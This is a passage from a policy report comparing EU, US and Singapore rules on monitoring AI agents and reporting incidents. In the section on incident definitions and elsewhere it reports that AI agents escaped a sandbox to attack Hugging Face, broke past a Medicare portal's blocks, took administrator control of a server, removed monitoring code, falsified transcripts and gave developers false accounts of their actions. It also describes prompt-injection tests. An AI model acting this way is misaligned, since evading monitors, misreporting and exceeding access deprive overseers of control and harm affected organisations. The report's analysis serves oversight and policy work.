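The first exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay in a sandbox. Their accidental escape does not seem to fit the definition, which concerns how a company chose to run its test. The Medicare case is less clear because that agent was researching medical spending on live websites, so a lawyer could argue that it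 was a real-world test from the start.

The exemption might make little difference. Without it, the duties to keep logs, provide a stop function and report serious incidents still would not have applied, because neither hacking exercises nor research on medical spending is a high-risk purpose. The Medicare break-in also might not have counted as a serious incident, since it injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and, as far as OpenAI could tell, exposed no patients' records.

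The rules for general-purpose models offer a better but uncertain route. A recital, which guides how courts read the law but is not binding, says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The code also calls for signatories to assess risks when they decide whether to continue developing a model. But Article 2(8) explicitly exempts both models and systems until they reach the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Tests of a model already on the EU market are easier to bring within the Act, because the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market.

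The exemption in Article 2(8) still requires developers to conduct their tests in accordance with EU law, so other rules, such as those on data protection, continue to apply. But those rules mostly address harm after it has happened, and a developer that follows them may still have no monitor on its tests.

### Dates and enforcement

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their authorities.

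| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in Annex III, such as the credit agent |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products and safety components under Annex I |
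| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The EU postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on monitoring after sale and on incident reports are in another chapter, so their start date did not change. However, they refer to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. A provider therefore seems to have no incidents to report under Article 73 until those rules apply.

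Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a lender's supplier puts its credit agent on the market in November 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to that agent until its design changes significantly, even if the supplier sells more copies of the same version. Developers often replace the models in their agents, which may shorten the exemption, but the regulation does not settle whether a new model is a significant design change.

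The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An EU implementing regulation covers the Commission's access for evaluations, which may include access to source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

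The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of many systems whose developer built both the agent and the underlying model. If OpenAI sells a coding agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises it. The Office can inspect the company's offices, order it to keep documents and data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if it refuses to cooperate. The Office will also receive the serious incident reports for the high-risk systems it supervises.

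Exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems that financial institutions provide. A separate company that uses the agent stays under national supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that splitting responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action on a failing agent. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is far too slow to stop a run, so the Act still depends on the provider and deployer to stop it.

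### Standards for logging and oversight

Detailed requirements are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers may use other methods, but if they apply a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that they meet the parts of the Act it covers.

Two draft standards matter most for failure detection. prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 specifies how to record events so that people can trace and audit a system's operation. Together they could clarify what Articles 12 and 14 leave open, such as which of an agent's tool calls should be logged.

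In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. This would save time but leave less room to correct a standard that handles agents badly.

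Researchers disagree about whether the standards will handle agents well. The risk management draft drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful because the drafts cover autonomous systems that act over many steps. They cite an example from the cybersecurity draft in which an email agent needs permission only to read messages, not to send or delete them. But much of the recent research on attacks against agents appeared too late for that draft.

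### What the Commission has said about agents

In a short answer about agents on its AI Act help page, the Commission considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents" and explains that the normal rules for systems and models apply. It also calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and mentions a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating agents' safety and security. The page has no guidance on how to build a stop function or what to log.

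More general guidance has also been late. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the draft on high-risk classification missed a February deadline. The public could comment on it until 23 June, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Such guidelines are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence how regulators assess particular systems.

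MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on incident reporting and on how responsibilities are divided between suppliers. Both would help with agents. For instance, a provider needs to know whether it must report a single mix-up between two loan applicants as a breach of fundamental rights, or only a pattern of such mistakes.

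The July regulation dropped a plan for a compulsory template for monitoring AI systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers three months before the first high-risk duties apply, but a system for collecting data from customers can take much longer to build.

The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, which lists the technologies for which an independent assessment body can seek approval. The annex puts agents among "other emerging AI technologies". This may help a provider find an assessor who understands agents, but it creates no duty to monitor agents.

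### Does the Act fit agents?

The Commission holds that the Act already covers agents. Nannini and colleagues broadly agree that its framework addresses the risks agents pose in principle. They advise providers to start by listing everything an agent does, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects. They then propose sorting the agent's actions into types, each with a default risk level that live data can raise or lower for a given action. One credit decision might go through automatically while another of the same type waits for an employee. This resembles the action-by-action grading that the Partnership on AI's framework allows, and Article 14 seems flexible enough to accommodate it.

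But they also reach a stricter conclusion than the Commission does. An agent that keeps memories or adapts to feedback can drift from the behaviour its provider assessed before sale. They argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace this drift, so the Act as written would keep some agents off the market.

*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, argues that the Act is a poor fit for agents. The paper reads the Act as assuming that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. Agents don't fit these assumptions well, because they can gain new tools after the sale and control over them is usually divided.

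They also question the Act's performance requirements, under which high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Accuracy makes sense for image-recognition software, because testers can compare its answers with known ones. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct answer for testers or a monitor to check its decisions against.

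The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, which represents computing professionals, raised similar doubts about oversight in October 2025. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, so its criticism of the standards is not fully independent support.

The two sides disagree more about how much the existing duties will achieve than about what the Act covers. Guidance could settle several of their differences, for example by listing the events an agent must log, explaining when an automated monitor counts towards human oversight, and giving examples of drift that requires a new assessment. The Commission could do this in the guidelines that the July regulation requires on deployers' duties, logging and oversight.

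Guidance could not bring ordinary coding agents into the high-risk category or remove the exemption for tests before release. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas, and it must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can reverse the result. Software development is not one of those areas, so covering coding agents in general would require the Parliament and the member states to amend the Act again.

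## United States laws and bills

U.S. states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, while Congress is still considering bills. The state laws apply to companies that train very large models. California's and New York's laws require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither explicitly requires anyone to monitor an agent as it works. Two bills from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia cover consumers' agents and incident reporting, and a House bill would have outsiders assess how developers monitor risk.

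### Which companies the state laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes amendments that gave the act some of the same key definitions as California's law.

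AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have the most duties, including publishing a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework.

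These thresholds exclude almost every deployer. A bank that runs its onboarding agent on another company's model, or a small firm that builds a coding agent on one, has not trained a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that New York's law exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

### What counts as an incident

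The two laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

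A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The Medicare break-in would probably not qualify. OpenAI's agent is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale. It got around the portal's blocks, but the deception clause only covers a model deceiving its own developer.

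The Hugging Face case is closer, because some of the agents put false entries in transcripts that they expected a scorer to check. A regulator could call that deceiving OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. The laws exempt deception in tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The regulator would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the definitions give no standard for judging that.

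In the October case that best fits the definition's wording, an agent removed monitoring from some code and then gave OpenAI a false account of what it had done. No outside organisation is known to have been harmed. The definition can therefore cover a failure inside a developer but miss a break-in at a government agency.

### Reporting without detecting

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives a developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Under New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate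 authority within 24 hours.

New York's wording makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the break-in had been reportable, a report would have been due by about 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. OpenAI did not contact the Australian government until 10 September.

Neither deadline would have helped OpenAI notice the break-in sooner. Both periods start when the developer learns of a problem, and a reporting duty does not by itself require the developer to look for one.

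The duty to report incidents may discourage developers from looking for them. BillTrack50 (2025) gives California's maximum civil penalty as $1 million. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's search of its old records cost more than $500,000 a day, so two days of searching cost more than California's maximum penalty. A developer that never searches saves that money and finds fewer incidents it has to report.

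The rules on frameworks partly counter this. A large developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These clauses come closest in the two laws to requiring someone to monitor an agent.

The developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially misleading statements about whether it does. If OpenAI promised in its framework to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, it would be legally required to do so. But the developer decides what to promise, and one that worries about penalties may promise less. New York requires more precision than California, as developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

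Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could help officials notice weak monitoring before an incident, if developers have assessed their monitoring honestly.

The reporting clauses do not require a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its agent. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, although officials may share them with some other government bodies. Services Australia could therefore have been unaware of the weakness in its portal even if OpenAI had reported the break-in on time.

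### Outside audits

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026 also concern outside auditing. An audit can reveal that a developer's monitors miss too many failures or that its staff dismiss valid alerts, though it can't stop an agent during a run.

A bill in Congress shows how this could work in detail. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte of California, has two kinds of outside review:

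| Review | Which developers | What the reviewer examines | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Every year |
| Independent verification | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Whether the framework, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

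A developer can pass the compliance audit by following a weak framework, which is also a limitation of the state laws. Knight Capital's internal assessment had a similar flaw because it mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended. The independent verifier can conclude that the monitoring is inadequate and recommend changes. Among the laws and bills compared here, the clause giving it this power gives an outsider the clearest reason to ask how many agent failures a monitor misses.

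Verifiers would need a federal licence and would have to show their independence from the AI industry. They would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and their reports would have to describe any material limits on that access. Wijk and colleagues had no legal right to such access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could set the limits of their work.

The bill also makes more incidents reportable. It copies much of the state definition but drops the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. It doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face attack would be hard to exclude, and the Medicare break-in could also count.

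A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. On 5 July, OpenAI found that its agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If that was a loss of control, a report to the Department of Commerce would have been due by 8 July, three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Officials might not have acted on the report, but OpenAI's managers would have had to decide whether they still controlled their agents.

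Violating the bill's reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A month's delay could therefore cost about $30 million, which gives the developer more reason to report promptly.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, is about agents that consumers use for tasks such as shopping and managing accounts. Its official purpose is "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let users send an agent of their choice. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who prefers an independent shopping agent to Amazon's Alexa.

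Under the U.S. Senate's June discussion draft, a company that offers an AI agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's special interface. The FTC could let companies register by attesting that they comply. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so some agents might operate for months before anyone checked them.

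According to the draft, an agent would have to:

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising or profiling;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing foreseeable harm;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request;
- get the user's specific permission before passing its authority to another company or agent.

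Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes this as "fiduciary-like" conduct, similar to what clients expect of a lawyer or financial adviser. The main concern is an agent that secretly serves somebody else, such as a shopping assistant that steers its user towards products that earn its maker the most.

A failing agent can do the same damage as a disloyal one, and many failures would breach these duties. Suppose a user asks for four printer cartridges and the agent orders forty. The agent has not followed the user's directions, but the bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to catch the error before the payment goes through. The agent would record the order in real time, but the record might go unread until the user saw a bank statement.

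The draft requires the company behind an agent to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that the agent meets its duties, which is the closest it comes to requiring monitoring. The FTC must write detailed regulations within a year of the bill's passage, and it could interpret this clause as requiring automated checks. If it doesn't, a company could argue that testing its agent before release was a reasonable measure.

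The draft also requires platforms to set privacy and security standards for agents and report suspected violations to the FTC. Platforms could deny access to agents that are unregistered or repeatedly facilitate fraud. A platform can recognise an agent that sends thousands of suspicious requests, but it can't tell that an order for forty cartridges is a mistake unless it knows what the user asked for.

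The draft Senate bill would make several of the architectural norms from the start of this report law. The FTC would have to ensure that a platform can verify a request made on a user's behalf, and that the user can easily revoke the agent's permission. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* says that companies would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, but the draft's authentication clause requires only a "verifiable request".

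The standards agency NIST would have 180 days to identify or write technical standards for these functions. The standards would cover limited permissions, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and auditable records. They would also make it easier to monitor agents the bill doesn't cover. Revocation lets the user stop an agent, but the user has to know that something is wrong.

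The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as if they were the user. The bill is written for agents that enter through a separate access point, where platforms can apply rules to them. Some agents look like an ordinary browser to websites, so a platform might not realise that one had bypassed this access point.

Goodman questions whether companies could comply. A reliable record of what an agent did and why might show that it had gone wrong or was serving someone else, but she argues that agents can't yet explain their reasoning reliably. It may also be hard to tell disloyalty from an honest misreading of what the user wanted. She thinks a law can still help by pushing developers to solve these problems, if public institutions are strong enough to support the work.

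Even a simpler record would be useful. Software can log the order for forty cartridges, the user's request for four, and the time of each without explaining the model's reasoning. A monitor could compare the two quantities and hold the payment.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also has no rule for dividing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent companies when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. If the agent company knew it would have to pay for the extra cartridges, it would have a stronger financial reason to catch the error.

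The bill would cover neither the Medicare break-in nor the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing the agents and no consumer had sent them to a large platform. Warner nevertheless cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced his AI bills on 21 July.

### The Secure AI Development Act

Warner's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), targets dangerous models more directly. Companies would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines frontier models by their capabilities instead of the computing power used to train them. A company that broke the access rule would have seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

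The government could not use this access to block a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would neither require official approval nor force a company to fix problems found in testing. The access rule also comes too late for many failures in tests of unreleased models, such as the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Incident reporting under the bill is voluntary. Within a year, NIST would set up a way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report confirmed or suspected incidents. A safety incident is any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the state one and can include near-misses. NIST would publish examples of what "materially increases" means.

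NIST would put selected incidents in a public database, leave out the names of those affected unless they agreed, and identify causes such as the AI system itself or how someone used it. It would have to consult the developer before publishing details of a safety incident. Submitted information would otherwise be exempt from disclosure.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, compares the confidential reporting system to safety reporting in aviation. When reports are confidential, companies may disclose mistakes they would hide if they expected punishment. For example, a bank might report that its agent had confused two applicants before any letter went out. NIST could then warn other banks about the risk of agents looking up applicants by name.

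Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the most embarrassing failures have the most reason to stay silent. In the Medicare case, such a scheme would have let OpenAI decide whether and when to report. A researcher or a victim could report instead, but Services Australia did not know there was anything to report.

Senator Mark Warner's office (2024) announced an earlier bill with Senator Thom Tillis that also included a voluntary database of AI incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would instead require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

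A voluntary scheme for reporting near-misses could work alongside compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Companies would have to report a break-in, but could share smaller mistakes without fear of a fine. Neither scheme would require them to monitor their agents.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, from the Associated Press, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

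Internal controls could include monitors on a company's agents, and an external auditor could test them. In that respect, the accord addresses detection more directly than Warner's reporting scheme. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its monitors would face no penalty under it. California's law would require a large developer that had promised the same monitors in its published framework to keep the promise or publish a revised framework with its reasons.

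The accord could still have some effect if the auditors publish critical findings or if customers ask to see them. Unlike the AI AGENT Act, it also covers internal tests, because a company can apply the controls to any agent it runs.

### Status in late 2026

None of the three federal bills in the table below has become law. The AI AGENT Act was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July, according to its official record, and was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the other Warner bill, S. 5061, as introduced.

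| Law or proposal | Status | Clause closest to monitoring | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must describe and follow their methods for identifying incidents | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same, described in detail | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
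| FRONTIER Act | House bill | A licensed verifier assesses risk monitoring | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| AI AGENT Act | Senate bill | "Reasonable measures" to ensure that agents meet their duties; real-time records | None set for platforms' reports to the FTC |
| Secure AI Development Act | Senate bill | None | None; reporting is voluntary |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and an external auditor | None with legal force |

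### Federal rules or existing law

Supporters of federal rules can point out that state reporting rules differ. A developer that learned of an incident might have three days to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California, while most states would receive no report. One federal report could replace the separate state reports. Both New York and California allow their officials to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own.

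The federal government is also better suited to some work, such as testing models for military or intelligence risks, which may require classified information that state offices don't have. Warner told the Senate that the worst national security failures often come from recognising a threat but waiting for a crisis before acting, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*.

A federal law could also weaken the current rules. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. If Congress passed that provision but made incident reporting voluntary, developers could have fewer duties than they have now.

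The case for relying on existing law is strongest for agents that companies use in their own business. The market access rule already covers an agent that trades shares, and a bank remains responsible for an unlawful refusal whether an employee or an agent wrote it. Businesses can also fill gaps by contract, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their agreements with agent suppliers. Rules for a particular industry, such as those for trading, can be more precise than a general law on agents.

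Existing law seems less adequate for consumers, who can't negotiate such terms. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that current rules on unauthorised payments and cancelled contracts are only partly analogous and don't fit cases where an agent had permission to buy but bought the wrong thing.

Protection is weakest where an agent harms an organisation that has no contract with the agent's developer. Hugging Face could investigate because it noticed the attack, but Services Australia could not sue or complain about a break-in it had not discovered. A rule requiring developers to monitor agents during internal tests would address this gap directly. The FRONTIER Act comes closest with its outside assessment of risk monitoring, but it covers only catastrophic risks from the largest developers. A verifier might therefore not examine whether a developer would notice another break-in like the one at the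 Medicare portal.

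## Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore has written voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, while California and New York regulate the developers of the largest AI models. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released the first version in January 2026. The launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. However, Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* (2026) notes that the World Economic Forum had released a similar framework two months earlier.

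Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is dated 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June. Its four parts cover limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users. Under the framework, if monitoring reveals an anomaly, the organisation should return to the first part and consider tighter limits.

### Limits before deployment

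IMDA says an organisation should first ask whether it needs an agent, since a fixed workflow may suit some tasks better. It then separates the impact of a failure from its likelihood. Impact depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, change systems as well as read them, or take irreversible actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to untrusted content. The Partnership on AI does not separate impact from likelihood in its three factors. The distinction is useful because an agent that reads the open web might do no more damage than one that reads only internal documents, but attackers have more chances to mislead it.

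The deployer should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, set procedures for routine tasks, and contain risky work such as running code. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to prompt instructions. If an agent must not delete records, the deployer should withhold the delete function, because a model may fail to follow an instruction not to use it. Where limits are less reliable, the deployer should add more monitoring or human review.

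Each agent should also have an entry in a central register and its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent. Its permissions should expire and should not normally exceed those of the person who authorised it. The last rule would not have stopped Amazon's Kiro agent, because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, but least privilege might have. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well for agents that serve several users or create other agents.

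One of the framework's case studies shows how hard it is to set these limits well. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight would be:

- The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, with only the user's confirmation.
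- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve.
- It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

A reviewer checks a sample of the first group every two weeks, on the grounds that all of these actions are reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to a file, that person may read it before the access is withdrawn, and withdrawing it can't undo the disclosure. The error could go undetected for two weeks, or longer if the sample misses it. Dayos reports that the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate.

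### Human approval and automation bias

The second part asks organisations to divide responsibility among managers, product teams, security staff and users, and to decide which actions need human approval. IMDA's list includes high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The framework refers readers to the Partnership on AI's 2025 paper for more examples.

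IMDA warns that approval can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well before. Requests for approval should therefore be short and state the risk clearly. Reviewers may have to write a justification for high-risk actions. Organisations should also track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they decide.

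These measures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A reviewer who rejects almost nothing may be careless, or the agent may rarely make mistakes. An organisation could find out which by including a few requests it knows to be wrong and seeing who approves them.

The Chinese technology company Tencent provides a more detailed example. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can write, test and deploy code. The default rules depend on the action:

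| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, valid for one session |
| Running commands | Approval, which then remains valid for that project or command |
| Making network requests | Approval |
| Using outside tools | Rules to allow, ask or deny, with an extra check the first time a new server connects |

Users can loosen the rules for low-risk projects so that they see fewer requests. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, it describes a database backup as a read-only operation that will not change the original. This is correct, but the command also creates a full copy of the data, which somebody then has to protect.

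Permanent approval is convenient, but a command that was harmless when approved can later reappear with a dangerous addition. CodeBuddy therefore monitors commands in real time. If a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for approval again. This combines failure detection with a blocking check that applies only when the earlier approval no longer seems to fit. The case study doesn't report how many dangerous commands the monitor has caught or missed, or how often it interrupts harmless work.

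### Tests and gradual rollout

IMDA wants organisations to test before release whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, handles errors, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. Testers should examine the whole run as well as the result, because an agent can reach the correct answer after opening files it was not authorised to see. They should also repeat the tests, since the same agent may behave differently each time.

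Google and Singapore's government tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one trial, an agent helping people apply for social assistance was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but it included them in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it received as required. In another trial, malicious instructions from a chatbot sometimes led an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. These results are among the framework's most useful because they describe failures, although the case study doesn't give failure rates.

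In January, IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). On 14 October, it launched a starter kit for designing tests, analysing logs and checking that safeguards work, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026). It also announced the first five companies accredited to test other organisations' AI systems. Four of the five are listed as contributors to the framework, so they helped shape guidance that may bring them customers.

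Because tests can't cover everything, IMDA recommends limiting agents at first to trained users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. The government technology agency, GovTech, applied all three limits when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems that held less data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking agents to other software.

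During that phase, GovTech began to build central logging and monitoring for the next one. It seems to have relied first on keeping the agents away from anything important, then added monitoring as their access grew, which is a sensible order if the early limits hold. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors.

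GovTech reports that it fixed network problems and simplified the set-up for outside tools. It also let users run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval, which reduced the burden on approvers. It says it tested its safeguards with simulated attacks, but the case study doesn't include the results or the number of failures during the first phase. The evidence therefore shows that a phased rollout is workable, but gives little indication of how much harm it prevented.

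### Logs, alerts and stopping

An organisation should choose what to log based on how it will use the logs, such as to stop an agent in time or to find the cause of a failure later. It should give priority to high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to databases. IMDA suggests monitoring the user's exchanges with the agent, the agent's tool calls and the model's reasoning separately, so that staff can see where a failure began. It warns that written reasoning may not faithfully explain an action. Nobody should be able to delete the records of failed runs. The attempts by OpenAI's agents to alter their transcripts support this precaution.

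The framework describes three ways to trigger an alert. Fixed rules can respond to attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a set time, statistical methods can flag behaviour that differs from normal runs, and other agents can watch for inconsistencies. A fixed rule alone might have caught the Medicare break-in.

Each type of alert should have a planned response. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review. A serious one may require the agent to pause until a person has assessed the alert, and a catastrophic malfunction may require the organisation to shut the agent down and switch to a fallback. If the approval system fails or nobody can be reached, the default should be to refuse the agent's action.

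IMDA doesn't say how many repeated calls are too many, or how soon an alert must reach someone. It would make little sense to set a single deadline, like the one in the EU's trading rules, for both a payment agent and one that summarises meetings. But leaving these limits open lets a deployer follow the framework with a slow monitor and a high threshold for repeated calls.

Organisations should also review changes to an agent after release. IMDA would allow a lighter review for refined prompts than for a new model. That may be too relaxed in some cases, since the Financial Stability Board has warned that new prompts can change what an agent does. Rerunning the most important tests after each change would take little effort and help guard against this.

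### Suppliers' agents and systems of several agents

A deployer often has limited insight into an agent it has bought, so IMDA advises it to settle security and data protection in the contract, and to ask for logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If the supplier can't provide these, the deployer should find another solution or give the agent less to do. For example, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines agents built into a supplier's software to that software, because their behaviour across several platforms may be untested.

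Systems of several agents can fail even when each agent does its job. In IMDA's example, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict. IMDA recommends testing such agents together, limiting the memory they share, and having them exchange structured messages instead of free text, which makes it harder for one agent to pass on unintended instructions. It acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far these systems create new kinds of risk. Testing is hardest when the agents belong to different organisations that cannot inspect each other's agents.

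### What end users can do

People who deal with an organisation's agent should know that it is an agent, what it can do, and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who use agents in their own work also need training in common failures. IMDA adds that staff may forget how to do a task once an agent has taken it over. A bank, for example, can't safely halt its onboarding agent if nobody remembers how to process an application by hand.

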